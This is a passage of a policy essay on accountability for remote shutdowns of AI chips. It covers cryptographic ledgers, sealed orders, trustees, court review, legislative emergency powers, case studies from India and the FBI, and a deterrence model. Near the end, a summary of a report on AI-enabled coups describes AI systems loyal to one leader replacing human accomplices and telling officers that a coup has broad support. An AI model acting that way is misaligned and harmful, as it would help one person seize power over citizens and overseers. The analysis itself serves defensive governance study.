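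A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a reader that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else. For example, an agency could prove that a sealed order covers exactly as many chips as a judge's sealed authorization allows, without revealing the number. Suppose that the judge's commitment is *C*₁ = *pG* + *r*₁*H* and the agency's is *C*₂ = *pG* + *r*₂*H*. Subtracting one from the other removes the secret number:

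*C*₁ − *C*₂ = (*r*₁ − *r*₂)*H*

The judge has privately given the agency *r*₁, so the agency knows the difference *r*₁ − *r*₂. It can publish the difference or use a full zero-knowledge proof to show that it knows the difference without publishing it. If the agency had increased the number of chips, a multiple of *G* would remain on the right-hand side, and the agency could not find a difference that passes the check.

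*Multiparty computation* lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. For example, three offices could work out how many sealed chip orders they have issued in total, without any office disclosing its own number. Suppose that the numbers are 5, 8 and 2. Each office splits its number into three random parts and sends one part to each of three servers:

| Office | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total |
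|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | −40 | 14 | 5 |
| B | −12 | 27 | −7 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 9 | −13 | 2 |
| All | 25 | −4 | −6 | 15 |

Each server publishes only the sum of its column, and the three sums add up to 15. Real systems choose the parts so that even two servers working together learn nothing about any single office.

*Threshold decryption* divides the power to read an encrypted message among several people. For example, any four of seven trustees could decrypt the reason for a chip order, while three could learn nothing.

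### AUDIT: sealed orders on a public ledger

Frankle and colleagues combined several of these tools in a system called AUDIT, which would replace Smith's cover sheets with entries on a public, append-only ledger. When a judge issues a sealed order, she posts a commitment to it and the date the seal ends. The police agency then posts a commitment to its request to the company, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Anyone can check the proofs and, once the seal has expired, ask the court to open the order.

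The system assumes that judges post honestly but may forget to unseal, and that agencies and companies may cheat. In 2016 police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under AUDIT, his requests would have needed a proof that they matched a commitment posted by a judge, and no such commitment would have existed.

A proof that identifies a particular order may reveal which judge approved the surveillance and when. The agency can instead prove that its request matches one order in a large group, such as all the orders from the past month. A chip agency could similarly prove that some court had authorized a shutdown without identifying the court.

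AUDIT also produces statistics for a system of about 900 federal judges. Each judge splits her figures into twelve parts, one for each regional appeals court in the design, and the twelve courts' servers calculate the totals together. As long as one of those servers is secure, no individual judge's figures leak. Frankle and colleagues measured how long the main steps take:

| Task | Size of the test | Time |
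|---|---|---|
| Calculate a total, with every judge taking part equally | 300 judges | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Calculate a total through twelve appeals courts | 1,000 judges | Under 20 seconds |
| Create a proof | Up to 1,000 commitments | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Check that two commitments match | Longest document tested | A few milliseconds |
| Check that a commitment matches one of 1,000 | Longest document tested | 338 milliseconds |

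A proof is only 287 bytes. Answering questions such as "how many judges issued more than ten orders?" takes much more computing than calculating simple totals, and the larger tests ran for tens of minutes. The tests simulated the judges on a single computer, so they left out network delays. But a chip log with a few sealed orders a day would need far less computing than the federal courts would.

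The proofs depend on a one-time setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several trusted institutions, such as the Supreme Court and other branches of government, generate the numbers together. One honest participant is enough to prevent forgery. A government that wanted to misuse a chip log would try to choose every participant, so chip owners and opposition legislators should take part in the setup.

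### Secret rules, inspectors and public notices

AUDIT assumes that the public knows the rules and only the cases are secret. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) considers governments that keep the rules secret too. Its proposed system would let an agency prove that its hidden records comply with a hidden rule. The system also prevents the agency from backdating records and holds it accountable for any deletion. For chips, an agency could commit to a secret shutdown policy in January and prove in June that it had followed that policy rather than one invented afterwards. That would expose some improvised abuses, though a secret policy could itself be abusive.

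*SAMPL* (Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2019) objects that AUDIT relies too much on the honesty and diligence of the people who post to the ledger. Agencies and companies may forget to post, and a company that catches an agency cheating may say nothing for fear of retribution. *SAMPL* also argues that AUDIT's proofs show only that an agency knows what a court order contains, not that it complies with the order. This second objection is a little harsh, because AUDIT can prove that the email address in a request is the one the judge approved, although the proof covers only what the agency committed to.

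SAMPL uses an independent inspector called the Enforcer, which could be part of an existing watchdog such as the Justice Department's inspector general. The Enforcer checks the dates and the account in every request and reply against the court order before forwarding it. The customer appears under a pseudonym and the emails stay encrypted, so the Enforcer doesn't learn whose data it is checking. When the seal expires, civil liberties groups can ask the judge for the keys to the order. In tests on four desktop computers, the main cryptographic checks for 30 people's email over 50 days took about ten seconds.

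An inspector in the same position could compare each chip order with its legal authorization before the order reached the chips. This would stop some wrongful orders, whereas a log only exposes them. But the system depends on the Enforcer being honest, and a president who can dismiss the inspector can undermine that.

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, Eurocrypt 2021) describes a system that uses cryptography to stop police from reading encrypted messages until they have published a notice. The notice must contain limited details of the warrant and a proof that it falls within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of targets. Police can then read only the messages the target sends after publication. Abuse would still be possible, but the public could detect it. Chips that require a log entry would apply the same principle in hardware.

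Reading messages sent before the warrant is much harder. It requires *extractable witness encryption*, which locks a message so that only someone with a proof of a certain fact, such as that a notice is on a public ledger, can open it. A general version of this encryption is unlikely to exist. A sealed entry for a chip order would probably need something similar to unlock automatically after 90 days unless a court had extended the seal, so for now people have to hold the keys.

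### Seldom's translucent ledger

*Seldom* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for opening secrets on schedule. It describes an anonymity network, based on Tor, in which police can ask to identify a user. A consortium of judicial bodies, privacy advocates and companies votes on each request. If enough members agree, they jointly decrypt the user's internet address so that only the police can read it.

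The consortium records its work on what Wagner and colleagues call a *translucent ledger*. The public sees immediately when police make a request and when the consortium approves one. The justification and each member's vote appear after a fixed delay. Extending the delay requires a unanimous decision, so one honest member can insist on publication. This presumably works because every member has a copy of the ledger and can publish it alone, but that means one careless or dishonest member could leak it early.

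A dishonest consortium would find it hard to keep a request off the ledger. It needs help from the computer through which the user's traffic left the network, and that computer responds only after checking a Merkle proof that the consortium logged and approved the request. In a test with 75 members, decryption took about 33 seconds, not counting the members' deliberations, which would be the slow part in practice.

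The published accounts of these five systems describe no deployment by a court, agency or network operator. AUDIT, SAMPL and Seldom have working prototypes, and Green and colleagues say they are not proposing their system for real-world use. The measured running times suggest that computing power is not the main obstacle for a chip log. No one has tested whether officials would follow the procedures under pressure.

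### A sealed order from start to finish

The following example combines these components into a procedure for chips. Nobody appears to have built or tested such a procedure. An informant tells investigators that a company is about to give a powerful AI model to a foreign army. The model runs on 3,000 of the company's chips, and the agency wants to disable them without exposing the informant.

1. On March 1, a judge reads the evidence in private, authorizes the shutdown and approves a 90-day seal. She posts a commitment to her authorization in the log. If there had been no time to see a judge, the agency could have hidden the details on its own authority for only three days.
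2. The agency writes the order and makes separate commitments to the company's name, the list of chips and the reason, so that it can open one without the others. It encrypts the contents and the random strings so that any four of seven trustees can decrypt them, and sends each trustee the encrypted file. A zero-knowledge proof assures the trustees that the file matches the commitments and isn't gibberish.
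3. At 9:00 a.m. on March 2, the agency submits the entry. Anyone can immediately read the category ("chips disabled, suspected export violation"), the count (3,000 chips), the agency's key, the decision number and the date on which the seal ends, May 31. The entry includes a proof that the hidden company is the one the judge named.
4. Within a minute, witnesses have countersigned the new tree head and the agency sends the order to the chips. Each chip hashes the list's Merkle root with its random string and compares the result with the commitment in the log. It also checks its own place on the list and ignores the order if its place is higher than 3,000. The agency therefore can't disable 30,000 chips under an entry that admits to 3,000.
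5. The chips stop. The company receives the opened list but not the reason, so it can prove which entry concerns it unless the judge has forbidden it to speak.
6. If the agency wants more time, it has to apply by May 21. A judge who agrees posts a new public entry with the new end date, the number of earlier extensions and the fields that remain sealed.
7. On May 31, each trustee's computer checks the log and, if there is no extension, automatically publishes its share of the decryption. Once four shares are out, anyone can read the reason, hash it with its random string and compare the result with the commitment of March 2.

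The trustees hold the encrypted file instead of putting it in the public log because the log is permanent. If the file were in the log and the encryption failed in twenty years, anyone could read every informant's name, including names a court had kept sealed.

The proof in step 3 needs protection against copying. *Privacy-Preserving Compliance on Public Ledgers via Selective Disclosure Authorization Schemes* (2026) warns that somebody who sees a valid proof on its way to a public ledger may submit it as their own or reuse it. To prevent this, it describes tying each proof to the sender's address. A chip log should also tie each proof to the decision number, so that the agency can't use one judge's authorization for two shutdowns.

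Requiring more trustees to open an entry makes it harder to leak early but easier to keep sealed forever. If any *t* of seven trustees can open it, then *t* dishonest trustees can leak it, and 8 − *t* can keep it sealed by refusing to help. With a threshold of four, either abuse takes four people. A government worried about leaks would prefer six, but then two trustees loyal to the government could hide the reason for a wrongful shutdown.

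### When the log and the event differ

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force a log to match what happened. An agency might commit to one request and send the company another. The researchers expect the company to report this, because otherwise it might look complicit. But if the agency and company work together, they can post nothing or a consistent set of lies. Panwar and colleagues likewise assume that the agency and company don't bypass the Enforcer, though they cite an official finding that phone company employees gave the FBI records in response to spoken and emailed requests without any legal process.

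Logging works better for chips than for surveillance in some respects. A chip's owner notices a shutdown, while most surveillance targets don't notice they are being watched, and chips can reject unlogged orders. Neither protection helps if the owner cooperates with the agency, for example to silence a customer the government dislikes.

AUDIT relies on criminal trials as its last resort against collusion, because a judge can ask whether police logged the surveillance that produced their evidence. A chip shutdown may never lead to a trial, so a chip log would need another occasion when an official has to produce the record.

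### Proofs of compliance with bad rules

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an order followed a rule, but not that the rule was just or that the facts were true. Suppose a rule allows an agency to disable the chips of any company on a threat list, and the president decides who is on it. If the president adds the opposition's main supplier and the agency orders the shutdown, the agency's proof that the company is on the list would be valid. An agency could also commit to false evidence from an invented informant, and the proof would still be valid.

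Secret rules make this worse, because even when an agency has obeyed a rule, the public can't tell whether that rule would shock them. Such rules can stay secret for a long time. The Brennan Center counted at least 74 Justice Department legal opinions on national security from 2002 to 2009 that were still classified years later, and about 30 significant opinions of the court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. A sealed chip order should therefore cite a published law, even if the facts of the case are hidden.

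### Leaks from timing and counts

Public fields can reveal sealed information. Frankle and colleagues note that in an area with little crime, disclosing that a judge has approved surveillance could alert a criminal organization. Judges could avoid this by signing anonymously as members of a group of courts. But if chip officials did the same, nobody could notice that one office was issuing all the suspicious orders.

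A company that runs exactly 3,000 chips might also guess from the count in the example that the entry concerns it, and disconnect before the order arrives. A chip agency could discourage this by adapting Seldom's tests, in which operators would send frequent trial requests that look real to the computers handling them, and reveal afterwards that they were trials. The agency could log decoy orders against its own chips and open each one soon afterwards. If it logged twenty decoys a day, a company that disconnected at every sealed entry would keep interrupting its own work. The public count would be too high until the agency opened the decoys, but the agency couldn't pass off a real shutdown as a decoy, because opening the commitment would show whose chips were on the list.

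Refusals are harder to hide than orders. If a log contains 400 renewal requests in a day and 399 receive public licenses, anyone can tell which request was refused, even if the refusal is sealed. The authorizer could seal its approvals too, but then only the owner would know whether it had received a license, and monitors would lose their best sign that a license has been withheld.

Statistics can reveal sealed information in the same way. If a region's total of sealed shutdowns rises from 14 to 15 in the week that a well-known cluster fails, readers will infer that the cluster was shut down remotely. For this reason, Frankle and colleagues advise against publishing totals too often. Courts and companies publish theirs once or twice a year, which would be too slow to reveal a series of shutdowns before an election. Monthly totals might be a reasonable compromise for details not already in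 the public fields.

### Pressure on trustees

A government could threaten trustees, prosecute them or replace them with loyalists to get an entry opened early, for instance to identify an informant who had embarrassed a minister. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes, 2018) uses the example of two dishonest parties sharing a secret to illustrate why it is impossible to identify every cheat, because an outsider may never see the message. Four trustees could likewise decrypt an entry in private and leave no trace in the log. They would be jointly responsible, since no three of them could have done it, but someone would have to discover the decryption before they could be held to account.

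A government that abuses its power over chips is more likely to want the trustees to keep an entry closed. Wagner and colleagues rely on honest members of their consortium to protect the network's users by deleting their keys if a hostile government is about to take over. If the trustees of a chip log did this, they would destroy the evidence against that government. They should instead keep copies of their keys abroad, or the log should have trustees from several countries, so that at least four keys are always out of any one government's reach. But an agency may object to storing its secrets where foreign intelligence services could get at them, and four foreign trustees could open entries without any domestic trustee's consent.

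### Seals without end

Public extensions solve the problem of forgotten seals, because an entry opens unless somebody acts to keep it closed. A compliant court could still extend a seal indefinitely. Keeping a chip order secret for as long as Nicholas Merrill had to keep quiet about his national security letter would take more than 40 public extensions of 90 days each. A monitor could count the extensions, and each one could prompt a newspaper to ask again, but the reason for the shutdown would still be secret.

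A legislature could make each extension harder to get than the last. The first might need one judge, the second a panel of three, and the third the consent of a senior legislator from the opposition. Seldom's requirement of unanimity is stricter still, and probably too strict for an informant whose life is in danger, because a single trustee could insist on publication. A safer rule would let courts seal an informant's name for life but set a firm limit on how long the rest of the entry could stay sealed.

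Even a single 90-day seal can be too long. In the hypothetical case, a seal that began when the chips stopped on October 7 would have hidden the agency's reason until January 5, about two months after the vote. Unless the company was free to identify itself, the public would have known only that the agency had refused to license 40,000 chips. A law could limit seals to 14 days for any action against more than 10,000 chips, with exceptions for informants' names and similar details. The agency would then have had to publish its reason by October 21, in time for voters to consider it.

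## Reviewing actions afterwards and whether that deters seizure

If the agency's reason had been published by October 21, voters would have learned why 40,000 chips had stopped, but publication alone would not have restarted the chips or removed any official from their job. Somebody needs the authority to examine the action, reverse it and punish whoever abused the power. Nobody appears to have published a review procedure for remote actions against chips. The procedure below builds on the log already described, and its deadlines are examples.

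| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| One minute after the log entry | The log operator's software notifies the owner, a federal court, an inspector general and the senior members of both parties on an oversight committee |
| 24 hours after the entry | The authorizer gives the court its case file, which must match the hash in the log |
| 3 days after the action takes effect | A judge hears both sides and decides whether the chips stay off for now |
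| 14 days after it takes effect | The court rules on whether the action was lawful |
| 30 days after it takes effect | The inspector general reports to the committee and publishes a version without protected details |

The log operator should send the notices because an official who wanted to delay a challenge could send them to an old address. If a judge has hidden the reason from the owner, the court can appoint a security-cleared lawyer to argue the owner's side, as British courts do in some national security cases.

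When an authorizer withholds a license, the log may have no entry from which to count the time limit for review. In that case, the time limit should run from when the authorizer misses its deadline for answering a renewal request. For an unexplained outage, it should run from when the independent inspector publishes a finding.

Suppose the agency in the hypothetical case logs its refusal on October 2. The court has the file on October 3, four days before the chips stop, and must hold a hearing by October 10. If the judge finds the stated breach of license terms unconvincing, the company loses at most three days of computing instead of five weeks.

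### Restoring the chips

A judge can order the agency to issue a license, but a chip responds only to a valid signature. The agency could appeal, or comply slowly and again attribute the delay to the database. To avoid this, the court could hold its own *restoration key*, which chips would accept for short licenses of perhaps 14 days. Five judges could each hold a share of the key, and any three could use it together.

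Chip makers would have to install the court's public key before any dispute began, because adding it later would probably need the authorizer's consent. The court's private key would also be a new target for thieves and smugglers. Chips could limit the damage from a stolen key by accepting a court license only with proof that the log contains a refusal or shutdown order against them. If the authorizer had refused 40,000 chips out of a million, a thief with the court's private key could unlock only those 4 percent.

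Other governance actions need other remedies. The court could cancel a throttling order with a signed message. To reverse a rule change, it would have to sign the old rules again under a higher number, because the chip rejects any rule set with a lower number than the current one. A signature can't repair a blown fuse, so the owner would need new hardware.

The law must also specify what happens if the three days pass without a ruling. Automatic restoration protects owners from stalling, but it could restart a dangerous model because a court was busy. A compromise would let the company resume serving existing customers with models already in use, while training stayed blocked. Its customers in the opposition party and the newspapers would then get their service back. The chips would have to distinguish serving from training, which the flexHEG baseline rules would also require, but early hardware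 may not be able to do this.

### Compensation and penalties

At about $30,000 each, 40,000 H100 chips cost $1.2 billion. Spread evenly over a five-year life, that is about $660,000 a day, so five idle weeks would waste $23 million, not counting lost customers. A small company could go bankrupt while it waited for a court to calculate its full losses. The law could set the daily cost of the chips as the minimum compensation and require the agency to start paying it when a judge finds the shutdown unjustified.

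Compensation for chip owners would come from taxpayers, so it would hardly deter an official who wants to seize power. It would mainly discourage carelessness, because legislators would see the payments in the agency's budget. Paying owners for honest mistakes as well as abuses would also make them more willing to accept emergency shutdowns.

The law should punish concealment more heavily than error. If an official could go to prison for misjudging a threat, the agency might fail to act against a real one, or hide its mistakes. An official who logs an action promptly and turns out to be wrong should therefore face no personal penalty. Signing an unlogged order, inventing a reason or ignoring a renewal request should lead to dismissal and, if deliberate, prosecution. Since a US president can pardon federal crimes, the law should also include administrative penalties that don't depend on a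 conviction, such as a permanent ban on approving chip orders.

Browser makers punished Symantec by rejecting its certificates, but a chip that rejected its only authorizer would stop working. A law could name a backup authorizer in advance and let a court transfer licensing to it. The backup would need to be independent of whoever controlled the first authorizer.

### Asking a court first

The alternative to reviewing actions afterwards is to require a court's approval beforehand. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed this for AI models in a confidential draft bill that Politico published on October 16, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring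 more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, and Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend it. The first suspension would last 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

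The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft bill doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model in use. Anthropic has promised to revise the bill's limits on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

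Anthropic had recently experienced the opposite. Before it switched off two models in June, administration officials and company executives dealt with the matter in a rapid series of phone calls, according to Politico. In a statement the day it switched them off, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent and fair process set by statute. Hashim reads the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch.

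In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, who argues that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse". Cimino compares the proposal with emergency powers over unsafe workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz replies that frontier AI could do irreversible harm, so officials should be able to act first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards. He adds that even the workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order without notifying the affected company.

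For chips, whether review should come before or after an action depends on how much time there is. A company can copy a large model in about 27 minutes, which is too little time for a proper hearing. Owners apply to renew a license ten days ahead, so a judge can consider a refusal before any chips stop working. The law could require prior approval for refusals and allow emergency orders without it, as long as a hearing follows within three days.

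Prior approval would protect the company in the hypothetical case only if the law counted silence as a refusal. The official never asked to suspend anything, so a rule about suspensions would not have applied. Automatic renewal would fix this if chips kept running until a revocation signed by a judge appeared in the log, because the official would then have had to persuade a judge.

A judge can still approve a bad order, especially after hearing only the government's side. A 45-day suspension starting on October 7 would have lasted until November 21, after the election. The company would therefore need a quick review even if a court had approved the shutdown beforehand.

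Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows the value and limits of review. A federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk in retaliation for public criticism and without a credible threat (Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). But a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A chip owner might likewise win a finding of retaliation and still have no working chips. Sending all challenges to one court would avoid conflicting orders, but a president would then have only one court to fill with allies.

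### Emergency power in legal theory

Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether officials should ever act before they have legal authority. Oren Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, argues that they sometimes may, if they openly admit what they did. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to excuse them. A legislature might pass a law protecting them from lawsuits, or leave them to face prosecution. Gross expects this uncertainty to make officials hesitate, because they cannot know in advance whether the public will agree that the emergency was real.

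A log that chips depend on would make part of that admission compulsory, because an agency could not disable a cluster first and decide later whether to disclose it. But Gross's proposal works only if the public is free to judge. If a shutdown silences newspapers and helps the government win an election, the public will judge it with less information and perhaps a less independent legislature. A popular government might also be forgiven for crippling a company that most voters dislike.

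In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman proposes keeping emergency powers within the law but making them steadily harder to extend. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. Further extensions would need 60, then 70, then 80 percent of the vote. In the 435-member US House of Representatives, 80 percent is 348 votes, so 88 members could block an extension and end the emergency. Ackerman would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and compensate innocent people whom the government detained.

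Chips could enforce a schedule like this by letting an emergency order lapse unless the legislature signed the extension with its own key. If the government had refused a license, the court would have to issue a new one with its restoration key. The schedule's early steps would still be weak against a president whose party controls the legislature. In the hypothetical case, a party-line vote on October 14 would have kept the company's chips off until mid-December. A law could therefore require a 60 percent majority from the start for any action that affects only a few named owners. The government would usually find it easier to assemble that majority for an emergency that threatened the whole country than for an attack on one company.

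### India's duty to publish shutdown orders

India has tested whether requiring officials to publish their orders restrains them. In August 2019, the government cut off phone and internet service in Jammu and Kashmir. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown in the Supreme Court. In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, decided on January 10, 2020, the court held that officials must publish shutdown orders so that people can challenge them. It also ruled out indefinite shutdowns and required a committee to review continuing ones every seven working days.

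The judges told the authorities to review their own orders instead of restoring service themselves. When another group challenged the slow speeds in 2020, the court referred the matter to a committee of senior officials, including representatives of the home ministry and the regional administration. High-speed mobile internet returned to the whole region only in February 2021, 18 months after the shutdown began.

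Many states also ignored the duty to publish their shutdown orders. In *No Internet Means No Work, No Pay, No Food*, Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation (2023) found that 18 of India's 28 states had shut down the internet at least once from 2020 to 2022, and that 11 of those 18 had not published their orders as the court required. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2021 that neither the telecommunications department nor the home ministry kept records of shutdowns across the country. In November 2024, the national government added a publication requirement to its own rules.

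The ruling had no obvious effect on the number of shutdowns. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 121 in India in 2019, the year before the decision, and the following numbers afterwards:

| Year | Shutdowns in India |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 109 |
| 2021 | 106 |
| 2022 | 84 |
| 2023 | 116 |
| 2024 | 84 |

The five-year average is about 100 shutdowns, or 18 percent below the 2019 figure. Protests, elections and exams all affect the total, so the ruling may have had nothing to do with the fall.

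The widespread failure to publish orders applies least to chips, because a chip that depends on the log would reject an unpublished order, whereas an Indian phone company can obey one. The weakness of the reviews applies much more directly. Officials sat on the review committees, the court set no specific penalty for failing to publish, and even a successful challenge did not promptly restore service. A chip log with the same kind of review would record shutdowns better but might not make them any rarer.

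Indian officials also usually defend shutdowns as necessary for public order, and everyone in the area can see that the internet is off. India's experience is therefore better evidence about open restrictions that a government is willing to defend than about covert seizure. An official who relies on a false story about a broken database has more to fear from publication.

### The inspector general and the FBI's letters

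In a United States case involving more concealment, Congress told the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, to examine how the FBI used national security letters, which demand customer records without a judge's approval. His 2007 report, *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters*, covered 2003 to 2005, for which the FBI's records showed more than 143,000 requests.

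Fine's staff compared the FBI's central database with 77 case files in four field offices. The files contained about 17 percent more letters than the database did, so the totals the FBI had given Congress were too low. The staff also found 22 possible violations in those files that the field offices had not reported, while the whole FBI had identified only 26 in three years.

One FBI unit bypassed national security letters altogether by sending phone companies at least 739 "exigent letters", which asked for records immediately and often promised that legal papers would follow. Many of the cases were not emergencies, and some had no open investigation to justify the request. In 2006, FBI officials issued 11 "blanket" letters meant to cover records on 3,860 phone numbers, largely to justify earlier requests after the fact.

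The review came as much as four years after the misconduct. The FBI responded by banning exigent letters, building a new tracking system and opening a compliance office. In a 2008 follow-up report, Fine credited the FBI with significant progress but said it was too early to tell whether the changes would solve the problems. Justice Department prosecutors later declined to bring charges over the exigent letters, and nobody went to prison.

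Much of this applies to a chip authorizer. An agency that keeps its own register may omit entries through carelessness as well as malice, and an outsider can find the gaps by comparing the register with case files. A tamper-evident log would have shown that the blanket letters came long after the requests they covered. The FBI would also have found it hard to send exigent letters to phone companies if the companies' systems had required proof of a log entry. Owners notice when their chips stop, so misconduct should be easier to detect than it was at the FBI, but it might be no easier to punish.

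### A toy model of deterrence

A simple calculation shows how much better detection could deter a seizure. It is a *toy model*, which means that the numbers are illustrative and nobody has estimated them for chips. Suppose that a leader is considering using governance actions to seize power:

- *s* is the probability that the seizure succeeds and disables the courts, legislators and inspectors who would review it.
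- *d* is the probability that, if it fails, somebody detects and punishes the leader.
- *G* is what the leader gains from success.
- *L* is what the leader loses if punished.

The expected payoff is

*sG* − (1 − *s*)*dL*

If the leader gets nothing by staying within the law, an attempt pays when this is above zero, which happens when

*s* > *dL* ÷ (*G* + *dL*)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the right-hand side becomes *d* ÷ (1 + *d*). With poor records and a 30 percent chance of punishment after failure, an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 0.23. If a log and a strong review process raised the chance of punishment to 95 percent, the threshold would rise to 0.95 ÷ 1.95, or 0.49.

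A log could therefore deter a leader who thought the plan had a one-in-three chance of success. It would not deter one who put the chance at 60%, because even certain punishment after failure raises the chance needed to justify an attempt to only 50%. A leader who expects to control the courts by the time they review the log has little reason to care what it shows.

The result also depends heavily on what each person stands to gain:

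| Who is deciding | Threshold when *d* = 0.3 | Threshold when *d* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader whose gain is three times the loss | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Leader whose gain equals the loss | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Accomplice whose gain is a fifth of the loss | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The accomplice might be the agency official who drops a company from the renewal list. That official may be promoted if the plan works and go to prison if it fails, so a log deters them far more than it deters the president. With the log in place, the official would want at least an 83 percent chance of success before taking part.

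The rise in *d* from 0.3 to 0.95 assumes that courts punish nearly every detected offender, because *d* is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that detection leads to punishment. Suppose that the chance of detection rises from 50 to 95 percent, but only 60 percent of detected offenders are punished. Then *d* rises from 0.30 to 0.57, and the threshold reaches only 0.36. In the exigent letters case, an inspector detected the misconduct, but prosecutors declined to act. If detection never leads to punishment, *d* is zero and even perfect records have no deterrent effect.

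The model also assumes that a leader who doesn't attempt a seizure is safe. A president who expects to lose an election and then go to prison may have little left to lose. If staying within the law already means an expected loss of 30 percent of *L*, the threshold with *d* at 0.95 falls from 0.49 to about 0.33.

Better detection could make an attempt more drastic. A leader who knows that cutting off one company will be public within a minute may decide to cut off every rival at once and arrest the judges too. Many leaders would not risk such an attempt, because it would need more accomplices and alarm more people. Stopping the rest depends on reducing *s*, their chance of success.

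### How publicity could lower the chance of success

Early warning is the more direct way. In the hypothetical case, the five days between the agency's deadline and the shutdown would give the company's customers time to move their work to another provider. The newspapers might then lose some features but keep publishing. A seizure that depends on silencing them would be less likely to succeed, even if nobody punished the official.

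Publicity could also help people resist together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Barry Weingast, 1997) models a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. If both groups resist an abuse, the ruler loses power. If only one resists, the ruler survives and the resisters suffer for it without achieving anything. A ruler can therefore abuse one group while rewarding the other for staying loyal. Weingast argues that a constitution helps by giving both groups the same clear idea of which acts they should resist.

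With chips, the ruler could cut off the opposition's supplier and give loyal companies extra computing. Suppose ten large chip owners would each defy the agency, but only if at least five others did. If each hears about the shutdown only through a private rumor, none can tell whether the others believe it, and they may all stay quiet. A public log entry gives them *common knowledge*: each owner knows about the shutdown, knows that the others know, and knows that the others know this too. They can then plan a joint response.

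Chip owners still have to agree that the shutdown was wrong before they respond together. The agency would supply a plausible reason, and loyal companies would readily accept it. The clearest signals for a joint response are therefore those that require no political judgment, such as an unanswered request, a missing judge's signature or an order that stays in force after its legal limit. Owners could agree in advance to go to court together if any of these occurred. A log filled with sealed reasons and vague categories would provide fewer clear signals.

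Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews with participants in coup attempts in Ghana, applies similar reasoning to soldiers. Most officers want to end up on the winning side and avoid fighting one another, so they act on what they expect other officers to do. Plotters seize radio stations to persuade everyone that the coup has already succeeded, because it will succeed if enough officers believe the broadcast.

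Anyone could check such a broadcast against a log outside the plotters' control. If the plotters claimed to control the country's computing, the log would show how many clusters they had shut down. But the log could also help them. If it showed that they had already disabled every independent cluster and that no court had intervened, undecided officials would have good reason to give in. Publicity lowers *s* only if the news is bad for the plotters or arrives while others can still act.

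Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) extends the argument to a future in which AI surpasses human experts in fields such as weapons development, hacking and political strategy. It likewise observes that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable. A leader who controlled the military's main AI adviser could have every copy tell officers at the same time that the coup had broad support. The report recommends telling more people who is using AI, for what purpose and with how much computing power, so that they can notice abuses and intervene. Where publication would be dangerous, it recommends giving the information to several trusted groups, including legislators from all major parties.

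Forethought also suggests that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would seize power only if they had an easy chance. This supports the case for a log, because a higher threshold deters opportunists. Forethought acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power, but hopes that other powerful people would defend those safeguards, since nobody can be sure in advance who will be in a position to seize power.

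The same report gives the strongest reason to doubt that publicity will keep deterring seizures. Leaders have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse or go on strike. If AI systems loyal to one person replace them, strikes and civil disobedience may become ineffective. The accomplice who wanted an 83 percent chance of success would no longer be involved, and citizens who learned together about the shutdown might have no effective way to resist it. A log is therefore likely to deter best while governments still need many people to cooperate.

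Forethought also wants autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch under human control, so that somebody can stop them if they join a coup. The log and its reviewers would have to handle such an order without delaying it, because the shutdown would protect the government from a seizure.

### A seizure in hours and a review in months

Review may not deter a seizure of power, because the seizure may take only hours while the review takes months. Plotters might need to disable a few clusters for only one night, while troops surround the parliament. The three-day hearing would come too late, and the judge might not be free to hold it.

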